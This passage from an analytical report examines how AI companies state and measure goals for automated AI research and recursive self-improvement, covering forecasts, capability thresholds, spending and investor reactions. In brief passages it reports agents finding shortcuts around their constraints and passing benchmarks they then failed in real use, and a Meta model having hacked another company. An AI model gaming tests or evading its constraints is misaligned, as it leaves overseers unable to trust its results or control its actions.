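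On 10 November, Anthropic relied on the policy's word "expects" to determine that it met the threshold. Its amended prospectus for its stock market listing, quoted in *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026), gave as reasons its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models. Zinner points out that this is consistent with the Mythos card, because the card concerns a single model and the prospectus concerns where the company's research is heading. Anthropic therefore declared a danger threshold met before its own measurements of released models required it to.

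### The AI Futures Project changes its forecast

The AI Futures Project's researchers had expected a later date. In April, *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026) moved Daniel Kokotajlo's median date for an automated coder from late 2029 to mid-2028. The researchers define an automated coder as AI that a leading company would keep even if it had to lay off all its software engineers. In August, *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* reported that their timelines had shortened only slightly.

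The forecast that changed in November is for when AI becomes a "superhuman AI researcher", roughly when a company would rather use only AI, with no human researchers, than have the world's best human researchers without AI. In August Kokotajlo, the most bullish of the team, gave this a 50% chance before 2029. Five days after METR's report, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, explained why the whole team had moved its forecast to 2027. They also gave a 35–65% chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work would arrive before 2028.

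They took METR's two figures and calculated, as above, that AI had raised the pace of progress 1.7-fold. That was five months ahead of their AI 2027 scenario. It was also a shock to their own model, since even Kokotajlo's version had given less than a 4% chance of such a speed-up by November 2026. They then estimated the date again in several ways:

| Method | Predicted date for a superhuman AI researcher |
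|---|---|
| Extend the recent growth in AI's research taste | July or September 2027 |
| Extend the speed-up that staff report | Mid-2028 |
| Extend Anthropic's figures on levels of autonomy | Late 2027 |
| Extend the growth in AI's contribution per index point | July or December 2027 |
| Keep only the runs of their full model that match a 1.7-fold speed-up | February 2027 |

Most of these methods depend on METR's estimate or on data from Anthropic, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it looks. The second row uses the kind of self-report that METR considered very weak, and the third relies on Claude's own ratings. An error in METR's 1.9 would affect several rows.

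The size of the change also depends heavily on which figure in METR's range is right. If Anthropic's pace has risen only 1.3-fold and AI accounts for 80% of the increase, AI's contribution is about 1.24-fold. At the top of the range, a threefold pace with the same share would imply a 2.6-fold contribution. According to Mowshowitz, Ryan Greenblatt, another forecaster, had expected a speed-up of 1.15 to 1.3 this year, so 1.24 would have surprised him very little. Lifland and colleagues published quickly because they thought the matter urgent. They warned that their modelling might contain errors but doubted that any would change the main conclusion.

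Their forecast assumes that the companies don't deliberately slow down. On 30 November Amodei announced that Anthropic would not begin pretraining its next model until January. It had planned to start in November, and it would spend the delay of six weeks or more on strengthening security and alignment. After training any model that advances the frontier, Anthropic would also wait 14 days before using it for research that makes future models more capable. Safety and security research would be exempt.

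These steps address the danger the threshold describes, since a model that waits two weeks can't immediately help build its successor. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* objected that nobody outside Anthropic saw the original start date or will see the new one, and that the company decides which research counts as safety work. The six weeks are also short compared with the spread of more than a year among the forecasts in the table.

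## Meta's superintelligence lab

Meta chose a goal beyond automating AI research. In June 2025 its founder and chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, put the company's AI teams into a new division to build superintelligence. He has said much less about whether AI or people would do the research needed to build it, and he made his most specific remarks on that two months before creating the division.

### Half the development, then most of the code

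In *Mark Zuckerberg*, an interview from 29 April 2025, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel described a theory popular at other laboratories. According to this theory, once a company fully automates software engineering and AI research, millions of AI copies could repeat, in weeks or months, all the progress from Meta's first Llama model to its fourth. Zuckerberg found this "pretty compelling" and gave it as the reason for Meta's work on coding. He said Meta was building a coding agent and "an AI research agent that advances Llama research specifically", both for internal use.

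Mark Zuckerberg guessed that within 12 to 18 months AI would write most of the code for Meta's AI efforts. Given a goal, he said, the AI would go beyond autocomplete to run tests, find problems and write better code than "the average very good person on the team".

Zuckerberg made a similar prediction at LlamaCon, Meta's developer conference. GeekWire quotes him as betting that AI would do "maybe half the development" within the next year. *Microsoft CEO says AI now writes up to 30% of company code* (Buntz, 2025) interprets this as the engineering work on future Llama models. Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, estimated on the same stage that AI had written 20% to 30% of the code in Microsoft's repositories. Zuckerberg had no comparable number for Meta, so outsiders had no baseline for measuring his prediction.

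Zuckerberg didn't expect automated coding to bring an intelligence explosion quickly, because a gigawatt data centre needs chips, permits and a power supply, which all take time. He gave the example of a team in Meta's advertising business that had tried to automate experiments by having an AI study every past one and propose new ones. The team already had more good ideas than it could test, because each test used computing power and needed hundreds of thousands or millions of users. Zuckerberg concluded that the AI would help only when its average idea was better than the ideas people were already testing.

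Zuckerberg's condition is stricter than it needs to be. Suppose the team can run 100 tests a month and has 300 ideas to choose from. An AI that adds 300 more ideas, most of them poor, still helps if ten of them are better than the weakest of the 100 the team would otherwise test, and the team can spot those ten in advance. If nobody can tell good ideas from bad before testing them, the average quality of the ideas is what matters, and Zuckerberg is roughly right. The value of an AI researcher would depend on research taste, which some of OpenAI's staff still found lacking in agents in November 2026.

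### Buying a laboratory

In spring 2025, Meta's models were falling behind. Fortune (2025), which published Zuckerberg's founding memo for the new division, reported that Llama 4 had underperformed expectations and that Meta had repeatedly delayed the largest version. Critics also accused the company of publishing misleading benchmark figures. Meta tried and failed to buy the AI search company Perplexity and Safe Superintelligence, which Sutskever founded after leaving OpenAI.

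Meta then paid $14.3 billion for a 49% stake in Scale AI, which supplies training data to AI developers (Infobae, *Automatizar toda la investigación en IA*, 2026). Scale's founder, Alexandr Wang, joined Meta as chief AI officer.

In a memo of 30 June 2025, Zuckerberg created Meta Superintelligence Labs and put Wang in charge, with Nat Friedman, a former head of the software platform GitHub, as his partner. The division combined Meta's existing model, product and research teams with a new lab for the next generation of models. The memo listed 11 recruits, of whom seven had worked on OpenAI's models, three had worked at Google and one came from Anthropic. Altman said Meta offered signing bonuses of up to $100 million, but his company was losing staff to Meta, and the memo has no pay figures.

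Zuckerberg wrote in a memo that superintelligence was "coming into sight", but he set no date for it. His only deadline, a loose one, was for the new lab's models to "get to the frontier in the next year or so". That is a target for model quality, and Meta could meet it with people doing all the research. He came closest to discussing automated research when he wrote that a growing number of agents helped to improve Meta's products and technology.

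### The "Personal Superintelligence" letter

Zuckerberg explained the goal to the public a month later in Meta's *Personal Superintelligence*, a letter dated 30 July 2025. He began by claiming that over the previous few months Meta had seen "glimpses of our AI systems improving themselves". He called the improvement "slow for now, but undeniable", but gave no examples or measurements.

The phrase "improving themselves" is as loose as "recursive self-improvement." John Thickstun, a computer scientist at Cornell University, pointed out in the Los Angeles Times' *Will AI models achieve the ability to improve autonomously?* (2026) that developers had for years used one generation of models to help write code for the next. If Zuckerberg meant only that, his claim applied to most of Meta's rivals too. A system that improved itself without people would have been remarkable, but three months earlier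 he had said that Meta was still building its research agent.

He then contrasted Meta with unnamed "others in the industry" who, he wrote, wanted to direct superintelligence centrally towards "automating all valuable work", after which humanity would live on "a dole of its output". OpenAI is an obvious candidate, since its charter defines AGI as highly autonomous systems that outperform people at most economically valuable work. He said Meta wanted everyone to have a superintelligence that helped them pursue their own goals, from creative projects to being a better friend.

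Personal superintelligence is compatible with automated research, because it concerns who directs the finished system, while automated research is a way of building it. A company could automate every stage of its research and then give each customer an assistant. Meta was already developing agents for its own research when Zuckerberg wrote the letter. The contrast with OpenAI has also narrowed since Altman and Pachocki wrote in June 2026 that they did not want a future in which everything was automated.

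Zuckerberg returned to the theme in August 2026 in *The Future is for Everyone*, where he wrote that "invention, not automation" would be superintelligence's greatest contribution and that he expected people to be able to use it "in the next few years". Chan and Ortutay (2026) noted in *Mark Zuckerberg writes 6,500-word essay calling concentration the biggest AI risk* that the essay appeared days after a Meta model had hacked another company.

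Zuckerberg's idea of invention includes a good deal of automation. He imagined AI helping people in every field by testing and refining hypotheses over weeks or months, which is close to what OpenAI wants from its automated researcher. The main difference is that in his version, each person supplies the goal.

### Reorganisations, departures and the Muse models

Fortune (2025) reported on 20 August, less than two months after the memo, that Wang was leading another reorganisation of the new division. In October Meta cut about 600 jobs from the division but spared the new lab. A month later Yann LeCun, who had founded Meta's long-running AI research group, announced that he was leaving to start a company.

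The overhaul produced its first model, Muse Spark, in April 2026. Wang, who according to Core Memory had "basically been in hiding" since he joined, then gave his first interview about the work. Meta next released Muse, a personal agent that carries out tasks for its user, and in October a stronger model, Muse Wonder. Zuckerberg called Muse Wonder "our first frontier model" in the company's third-quarter results (Meta, 2026).

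By that description, which relies on Zuckerberg's own definition of the frontier, the lab reached the frontier about 15 months after the memo. That fits "the next year or so" on a generous reading. Muse Spark arrived within the year, but Zuckerberg conceded that it had fallen short when he called Muse Wonder the first.

His predictions about code are harder to check. The 12 to 18 months he gave Patel ended between April and October 2026, and in July he said that agents had advanced more slowly than he had expected. He wrote in the August essay that Meta's engineers were making new apps "in a fraction of the time", but that doesn't show how much of the code AI wrote. Microsoft and Google have both given a percentage for their AI-written code, and Anthropic has published how its percentage changed over time. A similar figure from Meta would show whether his prediction came true.

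Meta seems to have wanted agents to do more than help with coding. *Mark Zuckerberg Had a Secret Plan to Replace Meta Staff* (Tangermann, 2026) describes a plan to replace employees with AI agents, which failed when Meta tried to carry it out. If the account is right, Zuckerberg was trying to automate work inside Meta while criticising other companies for wanting to automate work everywhere. Meta's headcount fell by 15% in the year to September 2026, to 66,775, but this alone doesn't show that agents took over the work, since companies cut jobs for many reasons.

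### The spending and how investors reacted

Meta's capital spending, most of it for data centres and chips, was $28 billion in 2023. For 2025 the company first planned to spend $60–65 billion. It raised the plan to $64–72 billion in April and, according to AdNews' *Mark Zuckerberg reports ‘glimpses’ of AI systems improving themselves* (2025), to $66–72 billion in July. It spent $72.2 billion that year. By October 2026 the plan for 2026 was $135–145 billion, about five times the 2023 figure.

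Zuckerberg has said he committed much of this money before he knew whether the new lab would succeed. On the podcast Cheeky Pint (*Muse Wonder*, 2026), he recalled that at the end of 2025, before he had seen the models, he was preparing to "write this check" for $100 billion or $200 billion and asked Wang, "are you sure this is going to work?"

Investors judged the spending mainly by what it would do for Meta's existing business. In August 2025, analysts told Fortune that investors were watching for better products that would sell more advertising, and that superintelligent models, if they ever arrived, were only a means to that end. In late October 2025, Meta warned in its quarterly results that spending would grow by much more in 2026 than in 2025. The shares fell 11%, according to Freedom Bunker's *META Erases Most Afterhours Gains* (2026).

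The spending plans may not have caused all of that fall. The same results included a tax provision of almost $19 billion, which took 87% of the quarter's pre-tax profit. But the shares also fell 9% and 8% after the last two sets of results before October 2026, which Freedom Bunker attributed to a market that "keeps paying Meta for products and charging it for the bill".

On 21 October 2026, Meta reported quarterly revenue of $64.6 billion, up 26% from a year earlier, and its shares rose more than 5% in after-hours trading (Gerut, 2026, *Meta’s revenue surges 26% to $64.6 billion*). The shares lost most of that gain the same evening, after the finance chief, Susan Li, said that bringing Muse to more people would require "significant investment". Capital spending for the quarter was $34.9 billion, or 54% of revenue. This exceeded the $32.8 billion in cash from Meta's operations, leaving free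 cash flow at minus $2.1 billion.

Meta also announced a new class of non-voting shares, partly to raise money for AI. It expected its superintelligence investments to take longer to pay off than those in its core business.

### Wang's forecast that AI will automate all AI research

Meta's clearest statement on automated research came from Wang, in posts on X in late November 2026. He wrote that "superintelligence is arriving", as Outlook India's *Beyond Human Intelligence* reported, and that what humanity did over the next year would have great consequences. According to Infobae, he thought models would clearly be intelligent enough to automate all AI research, and that the remaining work was to give them specialised knowledge, build the infrastructure and run the experiments.

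Wang was responding to an Anthropic mathematician's claim to have proved the Riemann hypothesis, a 167-year-old problem about prime numbers, with Claude's help. According to HeadTopics' *Metaワン氏のAI超知能への警告と再帰的自己改善への懸念*, a Japanese account of the posts, he considered AI research intellectually easier than the Riemann hypothesis and reasoned that an AI that could prove the hypothesis would have more than enough intelligence for the research.

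Other mathematicians had not yet checked the proof when Infobae reported on the posts. Outlook India described a smaller result, in which Claude improved a related bound from 41.6% to 67.2% but the hypothesis remained unsolved.

Even a correct proof would be weak support for Wang's conclusion. Mathematicians can check a proof line by line, and Claude started with a famous question that somebody else had chosen. AI researchers have to find the question, and answering it may take weeks of computing time. Wang acknowledged part of this when he listed experiments among the remaining obstacles. The advertising team in Zuckerberg's example also faced this obstacle, with plenty of ideas but too little capacity to test them.

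Wang also found it hard to imagine humanity keeping control of completely unrestricted recursive self-improvement. In a follow-up post he wrote that "this path is not inevitable" and said Meta had held back Muse for several months over safety. By then Zuckerberg was urging AI companies to use most of their computing power to serve people rather than for self-improvement. This was a considerable change in emphasis from July 2025, 16 months earlier, when he had presented self-improvement as a sign that superintelligence was in sight.

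### A goal without a target

Here are the five questions, applied to the three statements from 2025 that come closest to a declaration about automated research.

| Question | AI will write most of the code (April) | The new lab will reach the frontier (June) | Meta's systems are improving themselves (July) |
|---|---|---|---|
| What is promised? | More than half of the code for Meta's AI work | Models as good as the best | Nothing further |
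| By when? | April to October 2026 | "The next year or so" | No date |
| How will anyone test it? | Count the code, though Zuckerberg didn't say how | No test named, but public benchmarks exist | No test named |
| Who judges? | Meta | Meta, though customers and benchmarks provide a check | Meta |
| What would a miss cost? | Very little, since it was a guess | Customers, researchers and the share price | Almost nothing |

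The code prediction has a usable date, but it is a forecast and covers only one part of research. The frontier deadline is a real target, and missing it would have hurt Meta, but it doesn't concern automation. The self-improvement claim is a progress report without the measurement needed to make it useful. Wang's November 2026 forecast covers all AI research, so it is the closest to OpenAI's March 2028 target, but the accounts of his posts don't give the year he predicted.

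Meta's goal implies automated research. Zuckerberg has defined superintelligence as AI that surpasses human intelligence "in every way", and such a system would be better at AI research than any person. In that sense Meta's ambition is greater than OpenAI's. But Meta has set no date for reaching it, so it has no deadline to miss. The only period Zuckerberg named in the letter was the rest of the decade, which he thought would determine how people used the technology. He did not say that superintelligence would arrive by then.

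### Whether money is a better signal than a date

Meta arguably doesn't need a target date because it has spent so much. Altman and Pachocki could announce March 2028 in a livestream for almost nothing, whereas Meta paid $14.3 billion for a minority stake in a company whose founder it wanted to hire, and has let its free cash flow turn negative. A chief executive who thought superintelligence was a fantasy probably wouldn't do this, especially after the shares had fallen 11%.

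The argument is right about the cost but weaker on what the cost reveals, because Meta's chips, like Anthropic's, have other uses. Meta can use its chips to choose which advertisements to show, for example. It says its capacity lets it move resources between training, its core business and new products, and that its AI investments are already bringing in substantial extra advertising revenue.

The hiring is a more specific signal, because Meta can't reuse a signing bonus. But it mostly shows how badly Meta wanted better models after Llama 4. Outsiders can't tell from the offers alone how soon Zuckerberg expected AI to automate research. If he expected it to replace researchers within a couple of years, he might pay enormous sums to the few people who could get Meta there first, but he would also pay enormous sums for the best researchers if he expected people to remain essential for a decade.

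Zuckerberg owns a large stake in Meta, so he loses money when the shares fall, but other shareholders bear most of the loss and have little power to stop the spending. The new non-voting shares will let Meta raise more money without weakening his control. Spending on this scale would be stronger evidence of his confidence if investors could replace him, because it would put his job at risk.

Meta's spending is good evidence that it takes advanced AI seriously, but weak evidence that it expects AI to do AI research. Announcing target dates costs OpenAI far less, but observers can check whether it meets them. Meta could make its signal more specific by publishing how much of its computing power goes to self-improvement and how much to serving users. Zuckerberg has been pressing the rest of the industry on this split.

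## Google and the newer labs

Google has never set a date for an automated AI researcher, although it published measurements of AI speeding up its own training five months before OpenAI announced its targets. For most of the time since, its leaders talked about how much code AI wrote for them. In October 2026, cofounder Sergey Brin and chief executive Sundar Pichai began to describe the company's work as recursive self-improvement.

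### AlphaEvolve

Google DeepMind, the company's AI laboratory, announced AlphaEvolve in May 2025. AlphaEvolve is an agent that improves computer programs by trial and selection:

1. A person supplies a working program and a second program that scores it, for example by timing how fast it runs.
2. Gemini, Google's family of models, proposes changes.
3. AlphaEvolve runs each new version and records its score.
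4. It stores the best versions and shows some of them to Gemini as starting points for the next round.

Google DeepMind used AlphaEvolve to speed up one piece of Gemini's training code by 23%, which cut Gemini's total training time by 1%. AlphaEvolve also found a better way to assign jobs to machines in Google's data centres, which recovered an average of 0.7% of their computing capacity.

Amdahl's law explains the gap between 23% and 1%. A program that runs 23% faster saves about a fifth of its running time, so this one must have taken up only about 5% of the training. Google would need 69 separate gains of 1% to halve the training time. Still, 1% of a frontier training run is a lot of computing, and Gemini had helped to make its own training slightly cheaper.

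People chose which code to improve, though, and wrote the scoring programs. The method also needs a score that a computer can calculate quickly, which is easy for the speed of a program and much harder for the promise of a research idea.

Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, made a similar distinction on a panel with Amodei at the World Economic Forum in January 2026. He thought AI would automate coding and mathematics sooner than the natural sciences because answers in those two fields are easier to verify, and he thought AI still lacked the ability to come up with the question. He said it remained to be seen whether the loop could close without a person in it. He was more willing to put a number on AGI, giving it a 50% chance by the end of the decade, though this forecast does not commit Google to anything.

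### A quarter, a half, three-quarters

On an October 2024 earnings call for Alphabet, Google's parent company, Pichai (2024) told investors that AI generated more than a quarter of Google's new code, which engineers then reviewed and accepted. On Alphabet's *2025 Q4 Earnings Call* (February 2026), finance chief Anat Ashkenazi put the share at about half. By April it was 75%, according to Hindustan Times' *Sundar Pichai says AI now influences almost all code at Google*.

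The first 25-point rise took 16 months and the second took two. Coding agents improved quickly that winter, but the company may also have changed how it counted.

Even if Google measured the share of AI-written code the same way each time, that share would be a poor measure of output. Between the first figure and the last, the share written by people fell from three-quarters to one-quarter. If engineers wrote as much code as before, Google was producing three times as much in total. If the total stayed the same, engineers were writing a third as much as before, and Google had gained only the time they saved.

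Pichai has since given up on the number. In October he told the journalist Alex Kantrowitz that it was "meaningless", because AI now influences every part of the code. He pointed instead to a one-third fall in rollbacks, in which engineers withdraw a change and restore an earlier version. That is a better measure, since a rollback usually means something went wrong, though Pichai didn't say how much of the fall was due to AI.

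### Brin's treadmill and the Argon safety report

Brin has worked on Gemini since he returned to Google, and Business Insider reported that he had pushed for more resources for recursive self-improvement (RSI). In a video Google released on 14 October, he said the company was "starting to get onto that RSI treadmill". He said researchers and the model now worked "hand in hand" on the next version, and gave the Flash models, Google's smaller and cheaper line, as evidence. He expected Google to be a couple of models further on by the time anyone saw the video.

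Google published a more cautious account in the same week, when it opened its new flagship model, Gemini 4 Argon, to the public. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) covers the risk that AI accelerates AI research. According to a Russian-language summary of the findings, *Google заявляет о самоулучшающемся ИИ. Собственный отчёт компании не видит ускорения* (2026), Google DeepMind had seen no significant end-to-end acceleration of its research and rated the risk as low for now.

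AI writes more than 75% of Google DeepMind's production code. But staff handed only 11.9% of pull requests (proposed changes to shared code) entirely to an agent in September, up from 7.5% in April. The gap between these figures is a good reason to distrust any headline about AI-written code. If the fully delegated changes were typical of the work and now took people no time at all, the laboratory would write its code about 1.14 times faster.

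Argon solved only about half the tasks in an internal test, and people still chose the research directions, designed the experiments and diagnosed problems in training.

Google DeepMind also tracks Gemini's progress with an index built from 92 tests. The index rose by 0.091 points a month before 1 April 2026 and by 0.118 afterwards, an increase of 30%. The difference was not statistically significant, so chance could explain it, but six months of data from a handful of models could easily miss a real acceleration of 30%. METR said a figure that low wouldn't have surprised it even at Anthropic. Argon scored above the trend, which Google DeepMind attributed to more investment and computing power.

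The safety report also relied on a survey of 12 senior leaders and specialists. METR had criticised Anthropic partly for the small size of a staff survey, and this one provides even less evidence. They may know better than anyone where the research is slow, but the answer also affects their own teams and budgets.

Vihan Jain, who leads work on recursive self-improvement at Google DeepMind, sounded much closer to Brin. He wrote on X that the model was embedded in its own evolution. As a concrete sign, he said the post-training team had begun to ask for an allowance of Argon's time instead of chips. The anecdote is stronger evidence than the slogan, because researchers who give up chips for an assistant must think it is useful. OpenAI's staff only answered a hypothetical question about the same trade.

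Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* sets critical capability levels for machine-learning research, at which the company is supposed to strengthen its protections. In the September 2025 version, one level covered AI that had substantially accelerated progress compared with historical rates. The other covered AI that could fully automate the work of any Google team focused on improving AI, at a comparable cost. The second level defines an automated researcher more clearly than OpenAI did in its livestream, but Google has attached no date to it.

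### Pichai's twelve months

Later in October, Pichai was more cautious than Brin. "We are pretty far from the end state of RSI," he said in the interview with Kantrowitz. By this he seems to have meant AI that improves itself without human involvement. Big Technology's *Far from RSI?* quotes him saying that Google instead had "RSI loops along with AI researchers" in various parts of model development. He expected this collaboration to develop further into 2027.

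On Alphabet's third-quarter earnings call in late October, he told investors, "I would expect the next twelve months to see continued acceleration because of RSI." Search Engine Journal's *Google's Q3 2026 Earnings Call* (2026), a column by a search consultant, quotes the remark and takes it to mean that AI will improve rapidly.

The two statements are compatible, because a company can be far from AI that does research alone and still expect AI to speed up its researchers. The word "continued" is harder to reconcile with the Argon safety report, published two weeks earlier, in which Google DeepMind found no significant acceleration of research and attributed Argon's strong scores to money and chips. Pichai may have had newer evidence, because Google had just announced a stronger model, Gemini 4 Carbon. He may also have been thinking of software engineering in general, for which he called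 Argon a "huge point of inflection".

Google's engineering gains are good but modest compared with those of the other labs. Teams working on Chrome, advertising and Search shipped 35% more code with 30% fewer errors when they used Argon, according to Free Press Journal's *Google's AI Push Is Lifting Search*. In the simple model that Kwa applied to Anthropic, 35% more code makes an engineer about 1.16 times as productive, compared with 2.8 times for Anthropic's increase. The fall in errors should raise Google's figure somewhat. None of these teams builds Gemini, so the figure doesn't show how Argon affects AI research.

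Researchers at the labs expect more than Pichai does. Gladstone AI, a firm that advises on AI security, interviewed staff at Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind for a report in October, and most expected recursive self-improvement within three to 12 months. Either side could be better informed, since Pichai sees Google's plans as a whole while the researchers see the experiments. They could also mean different things by "recursive self-improvement", so the disagreement may be smaller than it looks.

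Pichai's remark is a forecast for the period ending in October 2027. He named no measure for the acceleration, so Google could cite almost any good year as confirmation. He could have used Google DeepMind's own index. By that measure, progress will have accelerated if Gemini gains more than 0.118 points a month over the year, and outsiders would then only need to debate the cause.

### What naming a date could cost Alphabet

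Alphabet's shares fell 8.7% in after-hours trading on the day of the call, as TheWrap's *YouTube Ad Revenue Jumps 9% in Third Quarter* (2026) reported. Investors were reacting to search advertising rather than to recursive self-improvement. Search revenue from advertisements had grown 12%, less than the 15% Wall Street expected, and investors worried that Google's new AI search had less room for advertisements.

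Google's delay of Gemini 3.5 Pro illustrates the risk of setting a date. Google presented the flagship model at its developer conference in May 2026 and planned to release it in June, but missed that date. Hindustan Times' *Sundar Pichai unveils strong Q2 results* reported that investors were asking whether Google had lost its technical lead. On the July earnings call, analysts from JPMorgan and Barclays pressed Pichai about slow releases, and he conceded that Google needed to improve at coding. NTV's *Google yapay zeka yarışında geriye mi düşüyor?* (2026), a Turkish report, described his tone as unusually defensive.

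Alphabet's shares fell even though Google's cloud business had grown 82% that quarter, against forecasts of about 64%. Alphabet was also raising its planned capital spending, so the delay can't fully explain the drop. But the delay gave analysts a simple failure to ask about on a day when the company had wanted to discuss its growth.

Google later abandoned the model. iDNES.cz's *Gemini 4 míří k uživatelům. Uvnitř Googlu ale budí pochybnosti a rozpaky*, a Czech article based on Bloomberg's reporting, cites an analyst's estimate that training a model of that class can cost up to $400 million. Dropping it may well have been the right decision, but Google could have done so with far less embarrassment if it had never promised the model for June.

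Pichai told analysts in July that Gemini 4 models would arrive at an "almost monthly" pace, and Carbon followed Argon within weeks. He was willing to commit to a release schedule, which his engineers largely control. Promising an automated researcher is different, because nobody knows whether the method works.

Publishing a target date carries less legal risk than it might seem. A 1995 US law gives companies considerable protection from shareholder lawsuits over statements about future plans or results, if they label them as forward-looking and warn investors of what could go wrong. Alphabet opens its earnings calls with such a warning. The protection doesn't cover claims about the present, so Pichai's forecast for the next 12 months is legally safer than a claim that Google's AI is already improving itself, as a carefully hedged target for 2028 would be.

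So the main deterrent to setting a public date is commercial. Google already earns about $128 billion a quarter, and the prospect of an automated researcher in a few years would add little to what most of its shareholders expect. Missing the date would revive the July questions. OpenAI had more to gain from a bold target in October 2025, because it needed to raise enormous sums on the strength of its future prospects. Google also has reasons for silence that have more to do with its competitors than its shareholders.

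Google may care as much as its rivals about automating AI research, despite its silence. In *Sundar Pichai*, the transcript of Kantrowitz's interview with him, Pichai said that frontier research is "ground zero" when Google divides up its chips, and that the cloud business forgoes revenue as a result. This is stronger evidence of commitment than buying chips, since customers are waiting for the capacity Google keeps. But he gave no amount, and "frontier AI development" covers ordinary training runs as well as research by agents. He also said that one reason to stay at the frontier is that a company there sees new capabilities earlier than others do.

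### Sakana AI's RSI Lab

By 2026 several smaller companies had made self-improvement their central purpose. Most of them, like Google, gave no target date and no test for whether they had succeeded. In June Sakana AI, a Tokyo company, founded a research group called the RSI Lab to redesign "the AI development process itself with AI".

Sakana AI had a longer record in the field than most. Its earlier projects each automated a different piece of the work:

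- LLM-Squared (2024) had a language model invent better ways to train language models. The result was DiscoPOP, an algorithm for teaching a model which answers people prefer.
- The Darwin Gödel Machine (2025) is a coding agent that rewrites its own code and keeps a family tree of its variants. It raised its score on a software-engineering benchmark by 30 percentage points, more than doubling it.
- ShinkaEvolve (2025) searches for better programs much as AlphaEvolve does, but with very few attempts. It solved one hard optimisation problem with 150.
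- ALE-Agent (2025) came first in a programming contest against 804 human entrants.
- The AI Scientist (2024–2026) produces ideas, runs experiments, writes papers and reviews them. Sakana AI published an account of it in *Nature* in March 2026.

These results are real, but "self-improvement" has a narrow meaning in the second. The Darwin Gödel Machine improved the software around a language model, such as its tools for editing files, but did not change the model itself. Better tools can improve the same model's performance only so far.

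Sakana AI's plan has four phases. The company would first build models designed for agents, then use them for automated research. In the third phase, agents would write, test and verify the code of the models they run on. In the fourth, the technology would spread to countries and institutions that can't afford huge data centres. Sakana gave no dates. At least the third phase describes something an outsider could recognise, though Sakana doesn't specify how much of the code the agents must write.

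Sakana AI is unusual in betting on efficiency. It argues that Japan has plenty of scientific talent but modest computing power next to the big American and Chinese companies, so its researchers need methods that learn more from each attempt. Pichai made a milder version of this argument when he told Kantrowitz that some scarcity of chips was good for Google's researchers because it "inspires creativity". The TasteVal results also suggest that good judgement can substitute for chips.

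If Sakana AI finds a way to get the same improvement from a tenth of the experiments, a laboratory with a hundred times as many chips can use it too. Sakana AI has said it will publish openly, so its lead would last only until a larger rival had read the paper. The plan makes more sense if the aim is to let Japan or a hospital build good systems for its own needs, which doesn't require beating anyone. Sakana AI describes the fourth phase in those terms, as a public good and not a "winner-take-all asset", but it also writes of reclaiming Japan's place at the frontier, a goal that open publication serves much less well.

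Sakana AI was unusually frank about its systems' failures. It wrote that its self-modifying systems had passed benchmarks and then failed in real use, and that agents had found shortcuts around their constraints. It called these failures the central engineering problem of recursive self-improvement. Owen and Bye saw similar shortcuts in much larger models.

### Start-ups built around the loop

Two American start-ups with similar names have raised far more than their records alone would explain. One of them, Ricursive Intelligence, wants to use AI to design better chips, which would train better AI, which would design the next chips. Its founders, Anna Goldie and Azalia Mirhoseini, led Google's work on AlphaChip, a system that lays out the components of a chip. In January 2026, about two months after its launch, the company raised $300 million at a valuation of $4 billion.

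Ricursive Intelligence is trying to speed up chip design, a bottleneck that the other companies mostly have to accept. Pichai told Kantrowitz that Google's computing power in October 2026 depended on choices he had made two years earlier. Faster design would shorten part of that delay, but factories would still need time to make the chips, so one full loop could take a year or more however good the AI became. A software loop, such as AlphaEvolve's, can repeat many times in that period.

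Recursive Superintelligence, led by Richard Socher, a former chief scientist of the software company Salesforce, aims to build AI that carries out AI research and improves itself. Press reports in spring 2026 said it had raised $500 million or more at a valuation of at least $4 billion.

Investors can accept a valuation like that without expecting success. If a company that automated AI research would be worth $1 trillion, an investor who thought a start-up had a 0.4% chance of doing so, and would otherwise be worth nothing, could reasonably value it at $4 billion today. Investors also count on the value of the staff, because a larger company might pay a great deal to hire them, as Meta's deal with Scale AI showed. Either start-up could therefore miss its goal completely and still repay some of its backers.

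### xAI and Alibaba

Elon Musk's company xAI has talked more about automating software companies than about automating research. In August 2025 Musk announced a project called Macrohard, a joke on Microsoft's name, and argued that AI should in principle be able to simulate a company that makes no physical products. An AI lab is largely such a company, but Musk did not say in the announcement that AI could simulate one, or when the project would succeed.

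The most specific forecast came from Jimmy Ba, a cofounder of xAI, who wrote on X as he left the company in February 2026 that recursive self-improvement loops would "likely go live in the next 12mo", or by February 2027. He no longer spoke for xAI, so the company loses nothing if he is wrong. "Go live" is also vague enough that Google could claim to have met the forecast already, based on Brin's description of how Gemini's researchers work.

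Alibaba, the Chinese technology group, declared its aims before any of the newer labs did. At its annual cloud conference in September 2025, chief executive Eddie Wu said AGI was only a starting point and the real goal was superintelligence. He described three stages in which AI would first learn from what people had written, then use tools to act on their behalf, and finally improve itself and surpass humans.

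Wu's third stage, which he called self-iteration, has two parts. In the first, AI would learn directly from raw data about the physical world, such as readings from a car's sensors, whereas today it mostly learns from what people have recorded. In the second, it would be able to build the infrastructure for its own training, improve the flow of data and upgrade the design of its models. This second part amounts to automated AI research. Wu placed it after AI had become a capable assistant, and OpenAI later put its intern and its researcher in roughly the same order.

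Wu gave no year for self-iteration, but he said Alibaba Cloud's data centres would use ten times as much energy by 2032 as in 2022. Alibaba had already committed 380 billion yuan, about $53 billion, to cloud and AI infrastructure over three years, and Wu said it would spend more. As with Meta, it is hard to infer much about automated research in particular from this spending, because Alibaba also sells computing power to other companies.

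## What the declarations tell rivals

Alibaba, Google, Meta, Anthropic and OpenAI can all read one another's statements about automated research. Rivals want to know how far ahead the company making a statement is, whether its method works and how much the winner stands to gain. That company may want its rivals to give up, or to slow down alongside it. Economists have studied announcements like these since the 1980s, and their results suggest that rivals should discount much of what they hear.

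### What words alone can convey

In *Strategic Information Transmission* (1982), Vincent Crawford and Joel Sobel studied a speaker who knows something a listener doesn't and can make any claim without penalty. The speaker wants the listener to act a little differently than the listener would with the same knowledge. In their main example, the truth is a number between 0 and 1. The listener tries to guess it, while the speaker wants the guess to be too high by b.

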